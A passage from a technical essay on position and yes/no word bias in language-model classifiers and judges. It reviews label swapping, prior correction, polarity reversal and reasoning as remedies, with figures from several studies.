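| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 10.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.0% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
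| Qwen3 32B | 7.3% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.0% | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Mean | 18.0% | 72.0% | 73.3% |

Combining the orders brought the flip rate to zero in every model. This always happens with two labels, so accuracy is the real test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't report a flip rate for their own version of label-order averaging.

Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but only three models improved, while four got worse and one stayed the same. Without Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini, average accuracy would have fallen by 1.3 points.

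### How much accuracy can two orders add?

With two labels, combining the orders can only change answers that flip, because when both orders give the same answer, so does their average. A single order picked at random gets half of the flips right on average, so combining the orders is more accurate only if it gets more than half of them right. At a flip rate of 18%, it could add at most 9 percentage points of accuracy.

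Qwen3 4B flipped on 61 of the 300 texts, and combining the orders gave it 30 more correct answers than the listed order did. If the two orders had been equally accurate, combining them would have had to give the right answer on nearly all 61. More likely, the listed order was less accurate for this model, and much of the gain came from no longer relying on it alone.

Many of the smaller changes in accuracy could be due to chance. Models flipped on an average of 54 of the 300 texts in this test. If combining the orders overturned 27 of a model's original answers on those 54 texts, and each change were equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, accuracy would typically move by about 1.7 points in either direction.

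Zhang, Yang and colleagues also ran a much larger test on 17,572 yes/no decisions from the public dataset BEV Decision Mix. Combining the orders raised accuracy from 81.20% to 81.37% in Qwen3.5 9B, or about 30 more correct decisions, and from 75.45% to 75.96% in Qwen3 32B, or about 90 more. Qwen3 32B did only slightly better than always giving the most common answer to each question, which would have scored 73.57%. On the 74 two-option items in another benchmark, average accuracy over eight models went from 67.7% to 67.6%.

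The swap improved Qwen3.5 9B's probabilities more clearly than Qwen3 32B's. Across all the decisions in the large test, including those with longer lists of options, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.070 to 0.049 for Qwen3.5 9B, but only from 0.198 to 0.191 for Qwen3 32B. The swap might therefore help someone who sets a cutoff on p(yes), even where it changes few labels.

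### Twenty options instead of two

Reordering the labels gave much better results with longer lists. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had eleven models sort bank customers' messages into 20 kinds of request and newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and averaged over all 20 rotations of each list. Accuracy rose in all eleven models on both tasks. The average rose from 66.5% to 73.7% for the bank messages and from 60.9% to 66.8% for the posts.

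Much of the mean gains came from one small model, SmolLM2 1.7B. It changed about nine in ten of its answers when the list was reversed, and averaging raised its accuracy by 26 points on one task and 35 on the other. Without it, the mean gains would be 5.4 and 3.0 points.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that two positions leave little position bias to average away. I'm not sure this is the whole reason, because 18% of the answers to the injection question flipped. Another reason is that with 20 options, averaging over all the rotations can give the right answer even when the original order and its reversal both give a wrong one. With two labels, the combined answer always matches the answer from at least one of the two orders.

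Even with long lists, averaging didn't beat the best order. In four combinations of model and task, the average over all rotations scored 0.3 to 2.3 points below the best single rotation and 3.5 to 9.3 points above the worst. Averaging is still useful because users rarely know which order is best, and it protects them from the worst one.

### Two ways to lower a bias score

Researchers often score position bias by counting how often a model picks each position. Ok and colleagues prove that this kind of score is the product of two numbers:

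pooled bias = flip rate × positional skew

Pooled bias is the standard deviation, across positions, of each position's share of all answers, after every option has appeared in every position equally often. Positional skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only from the questions that flip. The formula works because only flips can make the shares uneven. When a question doesn't flip, the model chooses the same option wherever it appears, so the question adds equally to every position's share.

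Take 100 texts, each classified in both label orders. The model gives 80 of them the same class both times. Of the 20 that flip, 16 go to whichever label is first and four to whichever is last:

| Texts | Answers in first position | Answers in last position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 that don't flip | 80 | 80 |
| 16 that follow the first position | 32 | 0 |
| 4 that follow the last position | 0 | 8 |
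| Total | 112 | 88 |

The shares are 56% and 44%, each 0.06 away from an even split, so the pooled bias is 0.06. Among the flips, the shares are 80% and 20%, so the positional skew is 0.30. Multiplying this skew by the flip rate of 0.20 also gives the pooled bias of 0.06.

A model with only 12 flips, all toward the first label, would have the same pooled bias of 0.06 (0.12 × 0.50). If the 20 flips had split evenly between the positions, the pooled bias would be zero, but label order would still determine the class of a fifth of the texts.

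Combining the two label orders makes the pooled bias zero along with the flip rate, whether or not the combined labels are any better.

### More consistent, and sometimes consistently wrong

Ok and colleagues compared several remedies on ten of their 12 benchmarks, those with four or ten options. They left out the two-option benchmarks because reversing two options just produces the other order, which the test already includes.

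One remedy was reversal. It combines each order with its mirror image, such as A-B-C-D with D-C-B-A, by multiplying the two probabilities of each answer. This picks the same answer as averaging log-probabilities. Another was prior correction, which estimated how strongly the model favored each letter from 5% of the questions and divided that preference out of the rest. They also tried a prior correction followed by reversal. The table gives changes in percentage points. Its last column is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter at which to put all the correct answers:

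| Remedy | Accuracy | Questions wrong in every order | Gap between letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 16.7 |
| Prior correction | +0.5 | +0.3 | 9.6 |
| Reversal | +2.8 | +6.2 | 8.2 |
| Prior correction, then reversal | +2.9 | +6.6 | 5.3 |

Prior correction mostly made the flips less lopsided and left their number almost unchanged. Reversal removed about a third of the flips.

The 6.2-point rise in consistently wrong answers is less serious than it sounds. In the example with 100 texts, suppose that combining the orders gives the right answer for 12 of the 20 texts whose answers flipped and the wrong answer for the other eight. A single order got ten of the 20 right on average, so accuracy rises by two points. The share of consistently wrong texts rises by eight points, but the model already got each of those eight texts wrong in one of the two orders. Ok and colleagues likewise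 found that about nine in ten newly consistent wrong answers had already been the model's most frequent choice for that question.

The combined label does hide the flips, though, unless the user keeps both original answers.

Adding prior correction to reversal narrowed the gap between letters from 8.2 to 5.3 points but hardly changed accuracy. With four options, reversal exchanges A with D and B with C, so it can't remove a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones. With two labels there are no inner letters, and if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the swap cancels all of it, leaving no position bias for prior correction to remove.

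### Agreement with ratings and with people

When questions have no agreed answer, researchers can still check whether the balanced answers match another measurement. Huang did this for the moral dilemmas. Besides the yes/no questions and numerical ratings, he had models state a decision in their own words, with no labels in the prompt. Two other models classified each reply and agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified.

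In 21 configurations, Huang correlated these free-text decisions with the ratings across dilemmas and found a median correlation of 0.87. The median correlation between the free-text decisions and the balanced yes/no answers was also 0.87. If a model has exactly 0.87 for both, the correlation between its balanced answers and its ratings must be at least 2 × 0.87² − 1, or 0.51.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the label swap alone. Huang's balanced answers combine "approve" and "oppose" questions as well as the two label orders, and the comparison doesn't show how much worse a single order would have done. The correlation could also be high even if a strong preference for "no" had shrunk the differences between dilemmas almost to zero, because a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

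Human scores provide a more direct check. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade stories and news summaries using a rubric, a list of what each score from 1 to 5 means. Each model graded every text ten times with the list in its usual order, ten times in random orders, and ten times in balanced orders that put each score in each position twice. The researchers averaged each set of ten grades and compared the averages with people's grades.

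The balanced orders agreed with people better than the fixed order did in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset, raising the correlation by 0.02 to 0.08. The other four results were inconclusive. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three different orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement.

Part of this improvement may come from averaging different grades rather than from reducing position bias. Xu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model that grades a text ten times in the same order almost always gives the same whole number. Ten different orders can give a mixture of 3s and 4s, and an average such as 3.4 can match people's grades more closely than a 3. Averaging the grades from several wordings of the rubric might also improve the match.

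Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering helps mainly when a model is strongly biased, but their data fit this only loosely. Gemma 3 12B had the second-strongest position bias on the stories, yet its agreement with people didn't improve. GPT-OSS 120B had the weakest bias on both datasets, but its agreement with people still improved slightly on the summaries.

They also measured position bias with only two scores on the rubric. With two scores, their measure, Cramér's V, equals the difference between the two positions' shares of the answers. Its average ranged from 3.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 17.2 for Gemma 3 27B. However, their comparison with human grades used only the five-point rubric.

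### When the options are long texts

Most research on swapping involves judges, which are models that choose the better of two responses. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 models. They found that position bias varied a lot between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the responses but only weakly on their length.

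In an earlier version of their paper, which covered nine judges, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) report how often each judge chose the same response in both orders. On a set of software-development tasks where the judge could not declare a tie, an early version of GPT-4 chose the same response for 82.8% of pairs and Claude 3 Haiku for 22.7%. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, each judge gave its most common answer at least 85% of the time, so randomness can't explain most of the inconsistency.

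The link with quality comes partly from how the 2024 version measures quality. It calculates the difference in quality between two responses from the judges' own verdicts, and counts an inconsistent pair of verdicts as half a win for each response. Inconsistent verdicts therefore make two responses look closer in quality, even if they aren't.

Newer judges still differ widely in how much position affects them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues had three models compare summaries in both orders and counted the pairs on which position affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs, and it chose the last summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329, with 273 toward the last summary and 27 toward the first. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the fewest, 142, and the most even split, with 68 toward the last and 38 toward the first. Verdicts on the remaining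 affected pairs followed no clear pattern.

Soumik (2026), in a different paper titled *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and concluded that the problem is now negligible. But he tested the models on 50 pairs of identical responses and let them call a tie, which is easy when the texts are identical. This tells us little about different responses of similar quality, where the judges in the other studies had trouble.

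Soumik tested how the swap affects accuracy by running each comparison in both orders, keeping the verdict if the two agreed and otherwise recording a tie. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points for four of the judges. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, the same rule lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so whenever the two orders disagreed, the rule discarded a correct verdict.

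Averaging probabilities avoids those ties but doesn't reliably raise accuracy either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares 18 judges on 1,850 pairs of responses, using one order and then the average of both, and calls averaging "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". One model, Qwen3.6, became significantly less accurate because averaging needs a valid reply in both orders. It lost 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the original order because its reply to the swapped prompt was unusable. A classifier can avoid this loss by falling back on the one valid answer and flagging the text.

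Swapping the two long responses that a language-model judge compares changes much more of the prompt than swapping "yes" and "no", so how often judges change their answers after a swap is a poor guide to how often yes/no classifiers do.

### Tests with "yes", "no" and a known answer

Few of these experiments use yes/no answers that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. The two by Zhang, Yang and colleagues do, but they swap the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

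*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) reports a third, very small test. A model answered a yes/no question about each of 32 invented cases twice, once with A standing for "yes" and once with B. With the simplest version of the prompt, it answered "yes" under one labeling and "no" under the other in 27 cases. It got 37 of the 64 answers right. Each of those 27 cases gave one correct answer, so the other ten came from the five cases where the model gave the same answer both times, and it was right in all five.

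That seems to support accepting a label when both orders agree. But when the prompt contained five copies of repeated material, the orders agreed in 12 cases and, by the same arithmetic, only four of those labels were right. Something in the prompt other than the order of the options may have biased both answers toward the same wrong label.

None of these three tests compares "Answer Yes or No" with "Answer No or Yes" while keeping the meaning of each word the same. Their results suggest that this swap would change accuracy only slightly on average, with larger gains for a model whose usual order is a bad one.

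## Do models favour "yes" or "no" whatever the order, and can that be corrected?

A preference for a word survives the label swap. Suppose the content of a message adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes", a preference for the word "no" subtracts 0.8, and the first position adds 1 to whichever label occupies it:

| Prompt | Content | Word | Position | Log-odds of "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-first | +0.5 | −0.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
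| No-first | +0.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Mean | +0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |

Averaging a model's scores over both label orders cancels the position bias but not a preference for the word "no". The mean can therefore stay negative, so that the model calls a message harmless although its content points to a threat. A preference for one verdict, such as "harmless", also survives the averaging. Unlike Huang, most studies don't separate this from the preference for a word, and they often show the labels in only one order.

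### Evidence of a lean toward "no"

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Braun gave five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in five wordings. For a contract clause, the neutral wording offered the answers "Valid" and "Void". The other four asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

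In English, changing from the neutral wording to the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers on the "Void" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Mistral Small 24B, for example, went from 690 to 2,088 such answers out of 3,394. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

"Yes" always came before "No", and the first class listed in the neutral wording was always the one that "yes" would later stand for. The neutral answers may therefore partly reflect a bias toward the first option, which would make the later rise in "no" answers look larger than it is.

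The counts for the disagreement wording don't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. A model asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid should answer "no" if it judges the clause valid. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first class 2,915 times in the neutral wording, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the disagreement question equally often, but Llama did so only 1,390 times. Braun compares this with the 479 times Llama chose the second class, and so reports an increase in "no".

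A better check is Huang's measure for approve and oppose questions, which is negative when a model favours "no". From Braun's English counts for the agree and disagree questions:

| Model | "Yes" to agree | "Yes" to disagree | Sum minus one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | +0.30 |
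| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.02 |

Four of the five models lean toward "yes" on this measure. Whether "yes" or "no" meant accepting the class named in the question, every model put fewer texts in that class than it did with the neutral wording. This looks more like a bias against whichever class the question names than a preference for the word "no", though the double negative in "No, I don't disagree" may also have caused errors.

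In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models answer as survey respondents with given backgrounds, and compared their two-way answers with their ratings. On 210 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, 74.5% of the ratings fell on the supporting side of a scale from 0 to 10. Support fell to 60.7% when the models had to say yes or no. It was also lower than in the ratings when they had to answer 1 or 0, at 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did, so the word "no" can't explain the whole drop. The midpoint of a rating scale also may not be the right place to divide support from opposition.

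Their second experiment used 213 news headlines:

| Format | Headlines classed as positive |
| --- | --- |
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, each meaning "positive" half the time | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

The models answered "no" to most questions of both kinds. They answered "yes" to 23.2% of the questions about positive headlines and 40.7% of those about negative ones, which gives −0.36 on the measure above. "Yes" came first in both prompts, so some of this could be a bias toward the last label. Some of the "no" answers could also be correct, since a neutral headline is neither positive nor negative.

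The lean toward "no" also depends on whether the model has the knowledge needed to answer the question. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted factual questions by whether each of four models already had that knowledge, then subtracted the model's accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" from its accuracy on those whose answer was "no". GPT-4o's gap averaged 0.00 on questions where it had the knowledge and 0.27 where it didn't. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gaps were 0.34 and 0.83. Mistral 7B's gap was only 0.06 on questions where it lacked the knowledge.

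When the models chose between two content-specific answers instead of saying yes or no, the gap on unknown questions fell to −0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Qwen. The sample prompts print "yes" before "no", and Song and colleagues don't report varying that order in the comparison. The pattern fits the earlier finding that order matters most when the choice is close. The models may also have a sensible habit of answering "no" when they don't know. "No" is usually the better guess about whether an obscure novelist attended a particular university, but not in a test where half the answers are "yes".

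### A direction that depends on the model

Newer evidence shows no general lean toward "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short reasoning problems. In one, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at a party and is asked whether it is true that he might be there. Some of the inferences are valid and some are not, and the questions come in affirmative and negated forms. The sample prompts don't list the labels, and the study didn't test label order.

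Hasan and colleagues define bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Scores ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, with 15 models above zero and 14 below. Even models from the same family could lean in opposite directions, with Qwen3 4B scoring −0.57 and Qwen3 8B scoring +0.28.

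For a classifier that asks a plain question, the affirmative problems are more relevant than the overall score, and they can give a different picture:

| Model | Overall bias | Accuracy when "yes" is right, affirmative only | Accuracy when "no" is right, affirmative only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.20 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
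| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.34 | 67.1% | 88.7% |

The lean toward "no" in Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B comes from the negated questions and disappears without them. Sonnet 4.6 seems to lean strongly toward "yes" on affirmative questions, but it may instead be mistaking tempting fallacies for valid inferences. "No" is the right answer to those questions only when the inference is invalid, so either tendency would produce the same numbers.

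### Subtracting the lean

If a word preference adds the same amount to the log-odds for every text, the user can estimate that amount and subtract it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tried two ways of doing this on 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Half were base models, and the other half were their instruction-tuned versions.

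The study uses two sets of questions, and in each set the correct answer is "yes" half the time. The first has 2,100 general-knowledge questions adapted from the COMPS dataset, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and the same question about a trolley. The second has 2,056 questions about short situations, adapted from the EWoK dataset. In one, Chao is making Yan's job easier, and the question is whether Chao is helping Yan. Each prompt contained either the question alone or the question after a one-line instruction and two solved examples. Neither version listed the labels as options after the question, so the study measures whether models favour "yes" or "no" but doesn't test the effect of label order.

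Bhatt and Ivanova define bias as

bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

The direction of the bias varied with the dataset and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families favoured "yes" on COMPS, but three of them favoured "no" on EWoK. Adding the instruction and examples switched the MPT models from "yes" to "no" on COMPS. Models trained to follow instructions had less bias on average.

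The first correction estimates the label prior without any context. The user gives the model only the marker that begins a text, reads the log-odds of "yes" at that point, and subtracts them from the log-odds for every question. The second uses similar questions. Bhatt and Ivanova ran the model on 80% of a question set, calculated the average log-odds of "yes", and subtracted that average from the log-odds for the other 20%. They rotated the split so that every question got a corrected answer. (Their description gives the adjustment the opposite sign, which would double the lean, but their results fit subtraction.)

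These are the relative changes in average bias and accuracy:

| Prompt and question set | Bias, no-context prior | Accuracy, no-context prior | Bias, average from similar questions | Accuracy, average from similar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone, COMPS | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Question alone, EWoK | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| With examples, COMPS | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
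| With examples, EWoK | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

A change of −100% removes the bias, −151% reverses it at about half its original size, and −208% reverses it at slightly more than its original size. The accuracy figures are also relative, so a 13.1% fall would take a model from 70% to about 61%, not to 57%.

The no-context correction overshot in three of the four conditions, probably because a model's preference for "yes" or "no" as the first word of a text has little to do with its preference after a question. The average from similar questions brought the bias close to zero every time, but this worked only because "yes" was the correct answer to half the questions in each set.

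### What happens when one class is rare

Subtracting the average score places the typical text midway between "yes" and "no". That is reasonable when the classes are equally common, but most forum messages aren't threats, so an unbiased model should have a strongly negative average.

Take 1,000 messages of which 50, or 5%, are threats, and a model that has no word preference and classifies them all correctly:

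| Messages | Original log-odds of "yes" | After subtracting the average of all 1,000 | After subtracting the average of a balanced sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 threats | +2.00 | +5.25 | +2.76 |
| 150 harmless but doubtful | −1.00 | +2.25 | −0.24 |
| 800 clearly harmless | −4.00 | −0.75 | −3.24 |

The average score over all the messages is −3.25. Subtracting it adds 3.25 to every score, which raises the 150 doubtful messages above zero. The classifier now reports 200 threats, three quarters of them false alarms. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, although there was no bias to correct.

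The last column uses a sample in which half the messages are threats. Threats average +2.00 and harmless messages about −3.53, so the balanced average is −0.76. Subtracting it leaves every label correct, and would also correct a real bias. If a preference for "no" lowered every score by 2.5, the model would miss all 50 threats, but the balanced average would also fall by 2.5, so subtracting it would give the same corrected scores as in the table.

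*Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a popular version of this correction that needs no labelled examples. It averages over the texts that the user wants to classify, so it has the risk listed in the third column. The no-context version doesn't depend on the mix of texts, but its reference point can be badly wrong, as Bhatt and Ivanova found. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that these methods all label a text "positive" when its log-odds exceed some reference value, and differ only in how they choose that value. A correction that uses one reference value for all the texts can't change their ranking, so it doesn't help someone who only wants to read the most likely threats first.

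Researchers noticed the problem with unbalanced classes early. *Beyond Prompting* (2022) argues that a correction of this kind had improved accuracy because the test sets happened to be balanced. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) also assumes equal classes, and lists this as its main limitation because realistic data often violate the assumption. A user who knows the true share of threats can choose a cutoff that produces it, but that share is often what they are trying to find out.

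Zhang, Yang and colleagues saw accuracy fall in this way when they tested AnyJev on the 46,320 decisions in BEV Decision Mix. They averaged over the orders of the options, then subtracted three quarters of the average score for each question. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.0% in Qwen3.5 9B and from 67.6% to 65.6% in Qwen3 32B. The loss was larger on the 17,572 yes/no decisions:

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3 32B |
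| --- | --- | --- |
| Both orders, no prior correction | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With the average over the test texts | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| With a prior from empty or meaningless inputs | 66.4% | 62.4% |

The classes were far from balanced. After the correction, Qwen3.5 9B barely beat the 73.6% accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and Qwen3 32B fell below it. Correcting with a prior estimated from meaningless inputs did even worse, although that method doesn't assume balanced classes.

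On the prompt-injection task, the same correction raised average accuracy over eight models from 73.3% to 76.2%, and seven of them improved. The classes in that task were probably closer to even. Two of the excluded models almost never changed their answers and both scored 59.3%, which is what they would score if they gave every text the same answer and that answer was correct for 59.3% of the texts. Prior correction can therefore fix a bias towards one answer that remains after the label swap, but the user first needs some idea of the class balance.

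A balanced, labelled sample avoids the assumption about the texts to be classified. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) used one to correct 12 newer open models, which leaned moderately toward "no" on yes/no questions. They found that 100 labelled questions were usually enough. On four sets of yes/no questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by 6.6 to 28.9 percentage points, but it added only 0 to 5.8 points for the version trained to follow instructions, which is the kind of model most classifiers use.

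The test sets were also balanced, so these gains don't show how well the method works when one class is rare. A rare class also makes the sample harder to build. If 5% of messages are threats, someone has to read about 1,000 random messages to find 50.

A correction estimated for one model, question set or prompt format usually doesn't carry over well to another. *RBCorr* tested such transfers and counted one as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between question sets met that standard, and only 10% of those between models or between prompt formats. A change to any of the three therefore needs a new estimate.

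### Asking the opposite question

Polarity reversal, which pairs each question with its opposite, needs neither labelled texts nor a known class balance. In the example at the start of this section, the log-odds of "yes" to "Does this message contain a threat?" averaged −0.3 over the two orders. If the user also asks "Is this message free of threats?" in both orders, the content contributes −0.5 and the preference for "no" still subtracts 0.8, so the log-odds of "yes" average −1.3. Because "yes" here means there is no threat, this is +1.3 in favour of a threat. Averaging −0.3 and +1.3 gives 0.5, the value from the content alone.

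The headline experiment gives some idea of how well this works. The models classed 23.2% of headlines as positive when asked about positive headlines and 59.3% when asked about negative ones, an average of 41.3%. That is close to the 39.9% from the ratings, which are a reasonable reference because Lu and colleagues found no systematic difference between them and human ratings. But both figures are averages over five models, so the match is only weak evidence that individual headlines were classed correctly. The preference for "no" also wasn't equally strong in the two questions. Compared with the K and L answers, asking about positive headlines lowered the positive share by about one point, while asking about negative ones raised it by 35.

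The main difficulty is writing two questions that are exact opposites. Antonyms often leave some cases uncovered, such as a neutral headline, which is neither "positive" nor "negative". Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, compared several ways of rewording yes/no questions and found that models were particularly likely to answer inconsistently when a word was replaced with its antonym.

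Adding "not" makes a question the exact logical opposite of the original but can make the answer ambiguous, as in "Is it not correct that this message contains a threat?" Hasan and colleagues compared such questions with versions that used "incorrect" or "invalid". Accuracy averaged 52.3% with those adjectives and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% with the adjectives to 17.5% with "not", while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model usually read the question as asking it to confirm the statement, as many people would.

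Small changes in the wording of a negative question can also reverse what "yes" means. In the English replies that Huang and colleagues classified, "yes" accompanied agreement 99% of the time after "Don't you think?" After "Do you not agree?" and "Do you not oppose?", it accompanied the attitude named in the question (agreement or opposition) only 22% of the time. If the user assumes the wrong meaning, averaging across the two questions cancels the model's judgment instead of its bias.

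Wordings such as "Is it false that…?" are less ambiguous, but they still make the task harder. In the probability benchmark, accuracy averaged 71.0% for "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% for "Is it false that…?", the smallest drop among the five question forms. A phrase such as "free of threats" avoids "not", but it may also be harder for models than the original question. Before using any pair, the user can try both questions on messages that are obviously threats or obviously harmless. If the model doesn't give opposite answers to the two questions, averaging them will add new errors.

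## What can be done instead of swapping, or as well, and at what cost?

### Telling the model to ignore the order

Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to ignore the order of the labels takes less compute than any other alternative to swapping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this, together with swapping, for models that judge pairs of responses.

*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey, describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project in which models choosing between two options were told to avoid position bias. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", this instruction made them choose the second option more often, by over 5 percentage points. The effect differed with other labels, and in one setup that had been more balanced, the instruction cut the share of option A to 26.6%. The essay doesn't report sample sizes or margins of error, so the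 exact figures deserve little weight. But Brucks and Toubia also found that telling models to disregard order barely helped.

A user who adds such a sentence still has to run the prompt in both orders to find out what effect it had.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out reasoning before they answer. Huang ran seven models both without reasoning and with a substantial allowance for it. As before, negative values mean a pull toward the last label or toward "no":

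| Model and reasoning setting | Position, without | Position, with | Word, without | Word, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.332 | −0.145 | −0.404 | −0.275 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.212 | −0.073 | −0.696 | −0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.127 | −0.022 | −0.146 | −0.163 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.094 | +0.017 | −0.225 | −0.057 |
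| GPT-5.5, high | −0.023 | 0.000 | +0.034 | −0.035 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | +0.005 | +0.010 | +0.007 | +0.100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.049 | −0.075 | −0.030 | −0.016 |

The position bias shrank in all four Claude models. In Sonnet 4.6 it nearly disappeared, but the preference for "no" didn't change. GPT-5.4 mini started with almost no bias and gained a lean toward "yes". Luna's position bias didn't shrink, although its verdict preference with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

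The Sonnet 4.6 result has two weaknesses. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behavior had already changed under the same name. The main analysis could also use only 31% of the planned prompt sets, because the model often printed its answer in bold with a full stop, which the strict rule for reading answers missed. A looser rule recovered nearly all of the sets, and the position bias still fell.

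Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of requests, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven, compared with 656 at the maximum setting. A user who relies on reasoning to reduce bias should check the token counts the service returns.

Studies mostly agree that reasoning reduces position bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on a model's thinking mode made its judgments 5 to 12 points more consistent on difficult chat examples, depending on which bias the researchers tested. One of the tests reversed the order of the two responses. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that document position affected reasoning models less when they answered questions about several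 documents. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) predicted that three reasoning models would each choose the first response 45% to 55% of the time, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

Asking an ordinary model to explain its choice before answering is riskier. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this on four small open models. The estimated position bias grew in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B) and changed direction in Qwen3 8B. The paper suggests that the written explanation may rationalize the bias. The models' choices also generally became more deterministic, so a larger estimate doesn't necessarily mean that position decided more choices. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found that judges had fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders when they skipped the explanation.

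Reasoning usually costs more than a swap. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* lists GPT-4o-mini's July 2026 prices as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, 656 tokens of reasoning cost as much as about 2,600 tokens of input, which is enough to run a 300-token prompt in the other order more than eight times.

### Free text and a second model

Another option is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model classify the reply. Huang did this with two judge models from different companies to check the balanced answers on the moral dilemmas. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified.

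Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. All 159 disagreements between them were about whether a reply had reached a decision. Reversing the order of the options given to the judge changed none of 2,257 verdicts.

This shows that a second model can reliably read a stated decision, not that the decision was correct. Ordinary classification may also produce replies that are harder to read. Most replies to a dilemma name an action, because the question is what the model would do. A reply about a doubtful message might be "This is hostile, but it could just be an angry goodbye." Huang's judges were weakest on replies of that kind. In a check of 120 hard cases, Huang agreed with one judge 87.9% of the time and with the other 78.3% on whether the reply had reached a decision. A classifier would probably produce many such replies on close calls, where label order matters most.

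Free-text answers can still show an order effect if the prompt names the classes, as GPT-5-mini's did in Huang and Zhang's open-restatement format.

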